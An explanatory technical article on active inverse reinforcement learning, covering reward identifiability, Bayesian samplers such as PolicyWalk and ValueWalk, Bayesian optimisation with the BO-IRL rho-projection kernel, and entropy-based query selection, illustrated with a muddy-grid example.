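# Active learning of reward functions with Bayesian optimisation in inverse reinforcement learning

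## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why the choice of questions matters

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores every step of a task, and the computer searches for behaviour that maximises the total reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the computer observes an expert, a person or program that already does the task well, and infers the reward function. This approach suits tasks such as driving, where people can demonstrate good behaviour far more easily than they can write a formula for it.

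*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the cost function behind an optimal control rule, and to economists of the 1970s who tried to determine utility functions from observations. Stuart Russell posed the machine-learning version in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for it.

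Demonstrations are sequences of states and actions that take the expert time to produce, and any set of them usually fits many different reward functions. In active inverse reinforcement learning, the learner chooses what to ask the expert next so that each answer rules out as many of these functions as possible.

### Rewards, policies and long-run value

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Its dynamics specify the starting states and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on, and an optimal policy has the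 highest expected return from every state.

Most of what follows rests on one further quantity, the long-run value of an action. Q*(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

where the average runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′.

*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) uses a small world of this kind, a six-by-six grid. Each step on ordinary path gives a reward of −1, the goal gives 100 and ends the task, and mud, water and lava carry penalties that the learner does not know. In a simplified piece of such a world, with γ = 0.9, a single muddy square lies between the expert and the goal. Crossing it incurs a penalty m and then gives the 100 one step later, so crossing is worth 90 − m. Walking round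 takes three path squares first and is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 72.9, or about 70.2. An expert who never errs crosses whenever m is below 19.8, so a crossing shows only that m is in that range, and penalties of 5 and 15 fit it equally well.

### Why demonstrations leave the reward open

Many reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. The extreme case is a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal and so fits anything the expert might do. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives a less trivial example, in which the expert's preferred action in one state leads back to that state with probability 0.4 and to two others with probability 0.3 each. The expert may value any of the three states.

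A whole family of alternatives comes from potential-based shaping. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory the extra terms cancel in pairs, with the γΦ(s₁) added on the first step cancelling the −γΦ(s₁) added on the second, and so on. In the long run only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends on the starting state, which the expert's actions cannot change. The long-run value of every action in a state s therefore shifts by −Φ(s), leaving the ranking of actions unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that these additions preserve the optimal policy, as does multiplying the reward by a positive number. They also proved that any other change may change the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment. More generally,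 policy invariance means that different rewards can lead to the same behaviour.

Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* that adding a constant c to every reward is the special case in which Φ equals −c/(1 − γ) everywhere. In tasks that end, this constant potential violates the definition in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), which requires Φ to be zero at terminal states. In the grid, adding 20 to the reward for every step would make wandering on the path forever worth 19/(1 − 0.9) = 190, compared with 120 for stepping onto the goal.

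Cao and colleagues show that even perfect knowledge of an expert's policy does not determine the reward when the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. With n states and k actions, the reward table holds nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n numbers free. With 36 squares and five moves, for example, there are 180 unknowns and 144 independent observed values, so 36 numbers remain free. These can take any values, because for each way of assigning a long-run value to every state, exactly one reward yields both those values and the observed policy. Watching the expert pursue the same reward under two discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to an added constant.

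Behaviour also leaves the reward undetermined in states that the expert never visits. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for fixed dynamics, behaviour identifies the reward only up to potential-based shaping and arbitrary changes in states that the expert's policy reaches with probability zero. In practice, demonstrations reveal even less, because a finite set also misses states that the expert rarely reaches, such as skids for a careful driver.

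Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity about the reward is harmless when all the remaining candidates lead to the same outcome in the intended use. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this holds for the standard models of the expert as long as the reward is used in the environment where it was learned. It is not guaranteed in a different environment. Suppose a step into the mud ends half the time in a ditch and half the time on firm ground. Penalties of 10 for the ditch and 0 for firm ground then produce the same behaviour as penalties of 5 for each, because both average 5. In a field where nine steps in ten end in the ditch, the averages become 9 and 5, which may call for different routes.

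### From behaviour to probabilities

Real experts make mistakes, so most methods assume a Boltzmann-rational expert, who takes each action with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s. The number β says how reliably the expert picks the better action. At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows the expert approaches perfection.

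The expert's mistakes help the learner infer the size of a reward. With β = 0.2, an expert facing the muddy square crosses it about 95% of the time if the penalty is 5 and about 72% of the time if it is 15, whereas a flawless expert would cross every time in both cases. The learner has to know β to use this difference, since halving β and doubling every reward leaves behaviour unchanged. Potential-based shaping also leaves behaviour unchanged, because it shifts all the action values in a state by the same amount and the formula depends only on the differences between them. Skalse and colleagues show that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential-based shaping and redistribution among next states of the kind in the ditch example.

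Ramachandran and Amir's proposal was to stop looking for a single answer and compute a probability distribution over rewards. The learner starts from a prior P(R) and applies Bayes' rule to the observed actions:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

The resulting posterior depends on the prior, which can encode outside knowledge about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the learner knows nothing about the reward, one concentrated near zero when most states carry negligible reward, and one with peaks at both extremes for planning tasks in which only a few goal states matter.

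For two candidate rewards, the rule multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the observed action. Rewards that differ only by shaping assign equal probabilities to every action in every state, so the ratio is always 1 and the odds never move from the prior, however many demonstrations are observed. No question in the same environment can separate such a pair. Many other pairs predict the same action in most states and different actions in a few, so whether an answer separates them depends on the question chosen.

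### An example with mud

Suppose the learner has narrowed the mud's penalty to two equally likely values, 8.8 (light mud) and 26.7 (heavy mud), and can ask the expert to act from one of three states.

State B is the muddy square described above. With β = 0.2, the expert crosses it with probability 0.9 if the mud is light and 0.2 if it is heavy. At state A, the alternative route is longer than the direct crossing but reaches the same amount of mud equally soon. The mud's penalty therefore cancels out, and the expert takes the direct crossing with probability 0.95 under both hypotheses. State C offers two equally good routes, and the expert takes each with probability 0.5 whether the mud is light or heavy.

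| State | P(cross), light mud | P(cross), heavy mud | P(light) after a crossing | P(light) after the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(At C, read "cross" as "take the first route".)

Bayes' rule gives the entry for a crossing at B as 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82. At A and C, each outcome is equally likely under both hypotheses, so observing it doesn't change the learner's beliefs.

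A and C seem to fail for different reasons. The learner can predict the answer almost perfectly at A, but cannot predict it at all at C. A method that looks for unpredictable answers would therefore try C first, even though the answer there is unpredictable only because the expert chooses at random, which has nothing to do with mud. Bajgar and colleagues' grid contains an extreme version of C, a "jail" square that nobody can leave. Every action there has the same effect, so the learner gains nothing from watching the expert in jail.

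### The active loop

A learner that only watches might see the expert pass through A a hundred times and still assign light mud a probability of 0.5. Two crossings in a row at B would raise it to 0.95. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure that exploits this difference. The learner computes a posterior over rewards from the demonstrations it already has. It then scores each possible query, here each state from which the expert could start, by how useful it expects the answer to be. It puts the best-scoring query to the expert, adds the answer to the data and recomputes the posterior. It repeats the scoring, querying and updating until the budget of demonstrations runs out.

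The hard part is defining "useful", and the published methods differ mainly in the score they use to measure it. They also differ in what they ask of the expert. Earlier methods mostly asked for the expert's action in one isolated state. Bajgar and colleagues argue that a driver would rather drive for a while in a simulator than label many unrelated snapshots. When the answer is a whole trajectory, a starting state can score well because of the states that follow it. For example, the learner can find out about the mud from a walk that begins at A and later reaches B.

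### Two costs and two goals

The loop uses the expert's time, measured in answers, and the computer's time, which goes largely on planning. It is easy to confuse the two when judging what a method saves. Every factor in Bayes' rule contains Q*, and obtaining Q* for a candidate reward means solving the whole decision problem as if that reward were the true one. The computer can do this without the expert, but Ramachandran and Amir already describe it as computationally demanding. Two hypotheses about mud require solving two such problems. Three unknown terrains with twenty possible penalties each require 8,000, and ten terrains require about ten trillion.

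Bayesian optimisation, a technique for finding the best input of a slow-to-evaluate function in few evaluations, serves mostly to reduce computation. Balakrishnan and colleagues use it to find rewards that fit a fixed set of demonstrations while solving fewer planning problems, and they ask the expert no questions. In the six-by-six grid, Bajgar and colleagues use it to score possible queries with fewer simulated answers, while the choice of query reduces the number of real answers needed from the expert.

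Whether a query is good depends on the goal. In reward learning, the goal is to learn the reward itself, for instance to understand what motivates a mouse in a maze or how drivers weigh speed against comfort. In apprenticeship learning, the goal is to act well, so the learner uses its posterior over rewards to compute a policy, called the apprentice policy. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward has the smallest expected loss.

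The two goals often call for the same questions, but not always. In the mud example, that theorem implies that an apprentice at B should cross as long as the average penalty is below 19.8. At even odds the average is 17.8, so the apprentice crosses. If the expert took the detour once, the average would rise to 24.7 and the apprentice would take the detour too. After the expert has crossed twice, however, the probability of light mud is 0.95, and even if the expert then took the detour, the average would rise only to 13.9. No single further answer at B can then change the apprentice's route, so a learner that wants the best average result has little reason to ask for one, while a learner that wants to know the penalty still has reason to ask.

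For safety, Bajgar and colleagues consider a stricter form of apprenticeship in which the regret, the value lost by following the apprentice policy instead of the best one, must stay below a tolerance ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If the mud is heavy, crossing at B loses 6.9. With ε = 5 and δ = 0.01, that loss exceeds the tolerance, and the remaining 5% chance of heavy mud exceeds the 1% allowed, so the learner would need four crossings in a row before it could stop.

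## Searching the space of reward functions: sampling and Bayesian optimisation

An active learner needs a posterior before it can score any question, and the direct way to compute one is to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward. In a small grid, the computer can use policy iteration. It starts from any policy, calculates the value of every action under it, switches each state to its best action, and repeats until no switch improves the policy. A robot arm has too many states to go through one by one, so the computer has to train a policy by trial and error. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) note in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that training a deep network for this easily takes hours, and that a sampler would have to repeat the training thousands of times.

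Later samplers save computation mostly by making each test of a candidate reward function faster, whereas Bayesian optimisation tests fewer candidates without changing how long each test takes.

### A random walk over rewards

PolicyWalk, the sampler that Ramachandran and Amir proposed, is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. It explores the posterior by a random walk that visits each reward function in proportion to its probability. Each reward function is written as one number per state, and the walk moves between neighbouring points on a fine grid. At each step the computer picks a neighbour at random and compares its posterior probability with that of the current point. If the neighbour is more probable, the walk moves there. If it is only a third as probable, the walk moves there with probability one third and otherwise stays put. This rule uses only the ratio of the two probabilities,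 so the computer never needs the constant that makes the posterior sum to one. After enough steps, the visited reward functions serve as samples from the posterior, and their average estimates the posterior mean.

Planning from scratch for every neighbour would be slow, so PolicyWalk keeps the current optimal policy in memory. As long as the policy stays fixed, the value of each action is a weighted sum of the rewards, which is quick to update. PolicyWalk plans again only if some action now has a higher value than the one the policy chooses, and it starts from the old policy, which usually needs few changes. In the muddy square example from the previous section, crossing is still the best choice when the penalty rises from 10 to 11, so no planning is needed. PolicyWalk would have to plan again if the penalty rose past 19.8.

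Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior over N states, the walk gets within ε of the posterior in a number of steps proportional to N² log(1/ε), provided that the largest allowed reward shrinks like 1/N. They say this condition is hardly a restriction, because multiplying every reward by a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But rescaling the rewards does change how reliably a Boltzmann-rational expert follows that policy. To model the same expert with rewards N times smaller, β must be N times larger, and the bound in their proof is exponential in the product of β, N and the largest reward. For an expert of fixed reliability, the bound on the number of steps therefore grows exponentially with the number of states.

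Ramachandran and Amir tested the sampler on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect expert, one that had stopped learning slightly too early and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The sampler came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less value. They also showed that, for an optimal and fully known expert policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the single most probable reward under a prior concentrated near zero. When the posterior has several separate peaks, its most probable reward may represent it badly.

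### Making each test cheaper

Chan and van der Schaar replace the random walk with variational inference, which picks a simple family of distributions and adjusts its parameters until one member lies close to the posterior. In their method, AVRIL, one neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, and a second outputs action values Q. Training maximises the sum, over recorded steps, of

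log P(a | s, Q) − KL(q, prior) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)),

where q is the reward distribution from the first network. The first term is high when the action values predict the expert's choices. The second penalises distance from the prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The third ties the two networks together: the difference Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) is the reward that the action values imply, and it has to be probable under q. The number λ sets the strength of the tie.

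AVRIL does not have to solve a planning problem inside the loop. Chan and van der Schaar estimate that this speeds up training by a factor of roughly the number of samples a random walk would need. AVRIL also works from records alone, which matters in medicine, where researchers cannot test half-trained policies on patients.

AVRIL's posterior is too narrow because its second network holds a single set of action values, which ties the reward distribution to a single policy. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) compared AVRIL with exact samplers on a three-by-three grid with a reward of 10 at the goal and −30 at the one unsafe square. After 50 demonstration steps, AVRIL's distributions for some squares were so tight that the true rewards of both the goal and the unsafe square looked extremely unlikely. This overconfidence is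 especially harmful in active learning, because a learner that is already sure of the mud's penalty will not ask about it. Bajgar and colleagues also tried using AVRIL to choose queries and found its uncertainty estimates unreliable.

Their own sampler, ValueWalk, keeps the random walk and reverses the direction of the calculation. It proposes action values and derives the reward from them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)].

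Suppose the proposed values are 80 for crossing the mud and 100 for the following step onto the goal. The reward for crossing must then be 80 − 0.9 × 100 = −10. This calculation replaces solving a planning problem. The likelihood depends only on the proposed action values, and the prior depends only on the derived rewards. A determinant corrects for the change from rewards to values, though Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out hardly altered the samples.

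The calculation is also smooth, so the computer can find its slope. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo follows this slope to propose distant but still probable candidates, whereas PolicyWalk moves to a neighbour. To separate the effects of the two improvements, Bajgar and colleagues also gave PolicyWalk the Hamiltonian proposals. They measured seconds per effective sample, where the number of effective samples corrects for the similarity of successive steps in a walk.

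| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, the better proposals alone made the sampler 13 times faster, and working with action values made it another 24 times faster. PolicyWalk and ValueWalk produced matching distributions on the smallest grid, so the speedup did not reduce accuracy. In both distributions, the goal's reward could be positive or mildly negative. It was negative only when the other squares' rewards were negative too, since an expert may head for an exit because it is attractive or because everywhere else is worse.

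ValueWalk also handles continuous states by replacing the table of values with a function approximator. In three simulated control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft), it came close to the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, though the two performed similarly with 15 demonstrations. But training took 2 to 19 hours, mostly on a graphics processor, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

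### Gaussian processes and expected improvement

Bayesian optimisation fits a cheap statistical model to the values of the slow function that the computer has already worked out, and uses the model to choose the next input. The usual model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a mean and an uncertainty at every input. Its kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. After some evaluations y with noise variance σ², and with a prior mean of zero, the prediction at a new input x has

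mean μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x),

where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of evaluated inputs and k(x) those between x and each of them.

With one exact evaluation and a prior variance of 1, these formulas reduce to a mean of k·y and a variance of 1 − k². If the evaluation gave 2, an input whose kernel value with the evaluated input is 0.9 has a predicted mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44. An input with a kernel value of 0.1 has a predicted mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.99, so the model has learned almost nothing about it.

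An acquisition function turns these predictions into a choice. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a candidate will beat the best value so far, counting zero if it fails to. When the aim is to find a minimum and b is the lowest value yet seen,

EI(x) = (b − μ)Φ(z) + sφ(z), with z = (b − μ)/s,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ its density.

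Let the best (lowest) value so far be 10. Candidate 1 has mean 11 and deviation 0.5, so z = −2 and its expected improvement is −1 × 0.023 + 0.5 × 0.054, or about 0.004. Candidate 2 has a worse mean, 12, but a larger deviation, 3, so z = −0.67 and its expected improvement is −2 × 0.252 + 3 × 0.319, or about 0.45. The computer tries candidate 2 because it has a one-in-four chance of beating 10 and might beat it by a lot.

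### BO-IRL: searching for rewards that fit

Balakrishnan and colleagues apply this procedure to inverse reinforcement learning in a method they call BO-IRL. The function to minimise is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations,

L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a | s),

plus a term for the dynamics that is the same for every reward. Here θ is the short list of numbers that fixes the reward, and π_θ is the optimal policy for it, with some randomness in its choices. In the mud example θ would be the penalty alone. If the expert crosses twice at state B, light mud scores −2 log 0.9 = 0.21 and heavy mud −2 log 0.2 = 3.22, so light mud fits better.

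In each round, BO-IRL uses expected improvement to pick a θ, finds the optimal policy for it by planning or reinforcement learning, scores the demonstrations under that policy and updates the Gaussian process. Unlike active methods, it queries the likelihood rather than the expert, as a referee of Balakrishnan and colleagues' paper also pointed out.

The uncertainty in the Gaussian process therefore differs from the uncertainty in a posterior over rewards. L(θ) is a fixed number that has not yet been computed, and one good planning run is enough to determine it. Uncertainty in the posterior can remain however long the computer runs, because more computation does not help distinguish between two rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well.

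### Why ordinary kernels fail

A common choice of kernel is the radial basis function (RBF), exp(−‖θ − θ′‖²/2l²), which treats inputs as similar when they lie within a distance of about l, the lengthscale. Policy invariance makes this a poor measure of similarity, because rewards with distant parameters can produce the same policy. Balakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a six-by-six grid in which the expert collects coins. The reward is an S-shaped function of the number of coins on a square, plus a constant θ₂. Raising θ₂ from 0 to 2 doesn't change the policy or L, but with a lengthscale of 0.5 the kernel value between those two rewards is exp(−8), about 0.0003. The model therefore treats them as unrelated, and the computer may run the planner a second time only to get the same value of L. After 30 evaluations, the RBF kernel and a common alternative, the Matérn kernel, both gave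 a poor approximation to L.

Their remedy, the ρ-projection, measures a reward by how it ranks the expert's trajectory τ against a fixed set of random ones, τ′, with the same starting state and length:

ρ(θ) = exp(R_θ(τ)) / [exp(R_θ(τ)) + Σ exp(R_θ(τ′))].

R_θ(τ) is the return of the trajectory under the reward θ. The formula comes from the maximum entropy model, which gives each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its return. The normalising constant is a sum over all possible trajectories and is usually impossible to compute, but it cancels in ρ. Calculating ρ requires no planning, only adding up rewards along known trajectories. With K expert trajectories, each reward becomes a point with K coordinates, and an RBF kernel on those points, called ρ-RBF, compares rewards by which trajectories they make more likely.

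Say the expert's trajectory has a return of 5 and two random ones have returns of 3 and 2. Then

ρ = e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³ + e²) = 148.4 / 175.9 = 0.844.

Adding a constant to every step raises all three returns equally, because the trajectories have the same length. If the returns become 15, 13 and 12, the common factor e¹⁰ cancels and ρ is still 0.844.

Balakrishnan and colleagues prove a more general result for potential-based shaping. Over L steps, shaping adds γᴸΦ(s_L) − Φ(s₀) to a return. The trajectories share their starting state, so −Φ(s₀) cancels in the ratio. The term γᴸΦ(s_L) depends on where each trajectory ends, and it shrinks to zero as L grows. Two rewards that differ by shaping therefore map to the same point in the limit of long trajectories, and they map to exactly the same point at finite length if all the trajectories end in the same state. Short trajectories can be some way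 from this limit. At γ = 0.9, 21% of the difference in potential between end states remains after 15 steps, the trajectory length used in the coin grid.

### How far the projection goes

Balakrishnan and colleagues go beyond the theorem and argue that, if the maximum entropy model holds, the projection sends all policy-invariant rewards to a single point, whatever the source of the invariance. Doubling the reward does not fit this claim easily. The returns become 10, 6 and 4, and ρ rises to e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e⁶ + e⁴) = 0.980, even though a perfect expert would behave identically under both rewards.

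A referee raised this objection in the published conference reviews, and Balakrishnan and colleagues replied that scaling does not count as policy invariance here because it changes the optimal stochastic policy. An expert who makes random errors makes fewer of them when the rewards double. This is correct for their model, and it is useful because the original and scaled rewards have different likelihoods, so the kernel should distinguish between them. But it narrows the claim to pairs of reward functions that agree on the probability of every trajectory, and for those the equality follows directly from the definition of ρ.

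When transitions are random, two rewards that produce the same behaviour can also have different values of ρ. In the ditch example of the previous section, a penalty of 10 for the ditch and 0 for firm ground produces the same behaviour as a penalty of 5 for each. Suppose the expert's trajectory begins with a muddy step that ends on firm ground, and two random trajectories avoid the mud. If the first reward gives returns of 5 for the expert's trajectory and 3 and 2 for the random ones, the second gives 0, 3 and 2. ρ then falls from 0.844 to 0.035, although a Boltzmann-rational expert would act the same way under both rewards. This problem does not arise in the four environments in which Balakrishnan and colleagues tested BO-IRL, because their rewards depend only on the current state.

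Another referee asked what guarantees that nearby points have similar likelihoods, and whether this requires so many random trajectories that the projection needs a lot of computation. The theorem doesn't cover this. In the experiments, five random trajectories per demonstration were enough for the coin grid, while a road network took 2,000. The same referee doubted that the method avoids estimating the maximum entropy model's constant. Balakrishnan and colleagues replied that the random trajectories all share the expert's starting state and length, so even a large number may not cover every possible trajectory and does not approximate the constant. The referee remained unconvinced. A fourth referee called the shaping theorem trivial. The review summary records that three of the four referees favoured acceptance and includes a request for further explanation of the theory.

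### Four environments

The coin grid's reward has three unknown numbers, and there are 50 demonstrations of 15 steps each. The road network, from the Swedish town of Borlänge, has 7,288 road links and 20,199 states; the learner has to find how drivers weigh travel time, turns and the number of links. In the Point Mass Maze, a simulated ball moves through continuous space towards a target, and the learner has to find the target's position. In Fetch-Reach, a simulated robot arm moves its gripper to a point in space. Balakrishnan and colleagues deliberately started each search among rewards that fit badly.

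The BO-IRL paper compares its method with PolicyWalk, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) and guided cost learning (GCL). AIRL and GCL train a policy network alongside the reward. A run succeeds if a policy trained on the learned reward earns as much true reward as the expert. The results below show the number of iterations needed to reach that level, with the success rate in brackets.

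| Method | Coin grid | Borlänge (simulated drivers) | Point Mass Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| BO-IRL, ρ-RBF | 16.0 ± 15.6 (70%) | 2.0 ± 1.1 (100%) | 51.4 ± 23.1 (80%) |
| BO-IRL, RBF | 30.0 ± 34.4 (50%) | 9.5 ± 6.3 (80%) | 28.0 ± 4 (20%) |
| BO-IRL, Matérn | 22.2 ± 12.2 (60%) | 5.6 ± 3.8 (100%) | 56 ± 29 (20%) |
| PolicyWalk | 630.5 ± 736.9 (80%) | 98 ± 167.4 (80%) | not run |
| AIRL | 70.4 ± 23.1 (70%) | 80 ± 36.3 (100%) | 90.0 ± 70.4 (80%) |
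| GCL | 277.5 ± 113.1 (40%) | 375 ± 68.7 (80%) | never (0%) |

The iteration counts exclude runs that never reached the expert's level, so they mean little without the success rates. In the maze, the RBF kernel needed just 28 iterations to reach that level, but it did so in only a fifth of its runs. All the success rates are multiples of ten per cent, which would fit ten runs per setting. If so, PolicyWalk's lead in the coin grid, 80% to 70%, is a difference of one run.

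BO-IRL needed about 39 times fewer iterations than PolicyWalk in that grid, but it probably saved less computer time than that. Each BO-IRL iteration includes a complete policy optimisation, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's original PolicyWalk replans only when the best policy changes. AIRL and GCL never fully optimise a policy for one candidate reward. When a referee asked for run times, the reply gave none but conceded that AIRL and GCL run faster per iteration. It argued that each returns only one reward, so finding several would take many restarts. The table does not show whether BO-IRL saves the expert's time, because every method in a column used demonstrations fixed in advance.

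Balakrishnan and colleagues also ran BO-IRL on 54 real journeys in Borlänge, where nobody knows the true reward. BO-IRL took only a few iterations to find rewards that fit the journeys well, and it found them sooner than AIRL and GCL did. However, the ρ-RBF kernel did slightly worse on this data than the standard kernels.

The other advantage they claim for BO-IRL is that it finds several rewards. In the coin grid and the road network, PolicyWalk concentrated its samples near the true reward, while BO-IRL found separate regions that fit the demonstrations equally well, including rewards that fit better than the true one. The comparison is confounded because PolicyWalk scores each action by the Boltzmann formula and BO-IRL starts from the maximum entropy model. After reading the reply, the referee who asked for the comparison was still unsure whether this difference in models explained the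 difference in results.

### When a better fit gives a worse policy

The Fetch-Reach experiment shows why a reward that fits the demonstrations better than the true one is a concern. The reward has two unknowns, a distance threshold around the target and a penalty for each moment the gripper spends outside it. By iteration 11, BO-IRL had found a small threshold, which makes the arm go to the target. By iteration 90, it had found a much larger one with a better likelihood. With that threshold, the arm avoids the penalty anywhere inside a wide sphere, so it can learn to stop well short of the target. The success rate of the trained policies fell in the later iterations, although the ρ-RBF kernel still did better than the other two.

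Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that blindly optimising the likelihood can lead to poor policies. They do not explain why the wide sphere scored better, but it may be partly because of how they measured the likelihood. The arm has no exact planner, so they trained a policy for each candidate reward function with a reinforcement learning algorithm whose results vary randomly, and averaged the likelihood over three training runs. A candidate can therefore score well because its policy was easy to train.

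Something similar happened in the maze. At iteration 4 the best-fitting reward placed the target close to its true position. Between iterations 9 and 20 the search moved to positions farther away that fit the demonstrations better, without a matching gain in true reward. (The appendix that reports this also says that the Matérn kernel outperformed ρ-RBF in the maze, which contradicts the success rates of 20% and 80% in the table.)

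More search cannot fix this kind of error, because the error comes from the score rather than the search. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest inspecting the rewards that BO-IRL finds and choosing among them, or passing them to an active method that narrows them down. An active learner could, for example, start the arm inside the wide sphere but outside the small one. The expert would then have to move the gripper closer to escape the penalty if the small threshold is right, but would have no reason to move if the wide one is.

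### From a few numbers to raw images

None of the four BO-IRL searches involved more than three unknown parameters, and Balakrishnan and colleagues left rewards with many parameters to future work. Samplers and variational methods have since moved towards such problems. The most recent is QVIRL, which Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues present in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It combines AVRIL's speed with ValueWalk's reversal of the calculation, fitting a distribution over action values and deriving the distribution over rewards from it.

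In continuous problems, that distribution is a Gaussian process over the action values, whereas BO-IRL uses a Gaussian process to model the likelihood of a reward. A neural network gives each state-action pair a mean, a standard deviation and a position in an abstract space, and the kernel turns distances in that space into correlations. The correlations are essential because demonstrations can reveal the differences between the action values in a state while their common level stays uncertain.

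Calculating rewards from action values requires the distribution of the highest action value in the next state. The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so Bajgar and colleagues use an approximation from 1961 that takes the variables two at a time. It uses exact formulas for the mean and variance of the larger of two variables, treats that maximum as Gaussian, and repeats the step with the next variable.

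Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on grids, the spacecraft landing task, simulated motorway driving and two Atari games, and describe it as the first Bayesian method for inverse reinforcement learning shown to learn from raw pixels. QVIRL also keeps the uncertainty about action values, which AVRIL discards and many active methods use to score queries. These uncertainty estimates are reliable only if the training data cover enough states, so they recommend also training on states the expert never visited, for instance from trial runs of the apprentice policy.

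## Choosing queries by uncertainty or by risk

The learner uses samples from the posterior to see which rewards are still possible, and then has to choose a state in which to ask the expert what to do. Choosing the state where the reward is most uncertain does not work, because the expert's answer may carry no information about the reward. For example, if only one action is available in a state, the expert takes it whatever the reward.

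Three published rules are based instead on the expert's behaviour or the apprentice's regret. The learner can compute all three from samples it already has, without working out how each possible answer would change its posterior. This saves computation, but it also means that none of the rules directly measures what the learner would learn from an answer.

### Policy entropy

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced active queries to the field. Their rule looks for the state where the sampled rewards disagree most about what the expert would do. Each sampled reward implies a probability that the expert takes action a in state s. The computer divides the range from 0 to 1 into K equal bins, finds the fraction μ(k) of samples whose probability falls in bin k, and averages the entropy over the actions:

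H̄(s) = −(1/|A|) Σ_a Σ_k μ_sa(k) log μ_sa(k),

where |A| is the number of actions. With logarithms to base 2, an action contributes 0 bits if all the samples share a bin and 1 bit if they split evenly between two.

In the mud example, the two hypotheses are equally likely, and the expert crosses at B with probability 0.9 under one and 0.2 under the other. These values fall in different bins when K = 10, so B scores 1 bit. At A and C, the hypotheses predict the same probability, so those states score 0 and the rule correctly selects B.

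In the simplest of the original experiments, the expert walks along a line of 21 positions from −1 to 1, towards a best point at 0.15 that the learner does not know. The first demonstrations cover only the three positions at each end, so the best point could be almost anywhere between −0.8 and 0.8. The rule then selects queries at 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, after which the learner has the optimal policy. This is roughly the bisection method, since the samples disagree most near the middle of the remaining interval and each answer removes about half of it.

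Lopes and colleagues also tested the rule on a 15-by-15 grid where only the goal's position was unknown. Averaged over 50 trials, it reached the same policy error as random queries with about a third as many expert answers. It had no apparent advantage on a 10-by-10 grid where every square had its own independent reward. They argue that in such a world the expert's action in one state reveals little about other states, so any rule can be at best mildly better than random choice. That seems too pessimistic, because the value of an action also depends on the rewards further along the route. In their 2024 paper, Bajgar and colleagues used a seven-by-seven grid with an independent reward in every square, and a rule based on expected information gain beat random queries.

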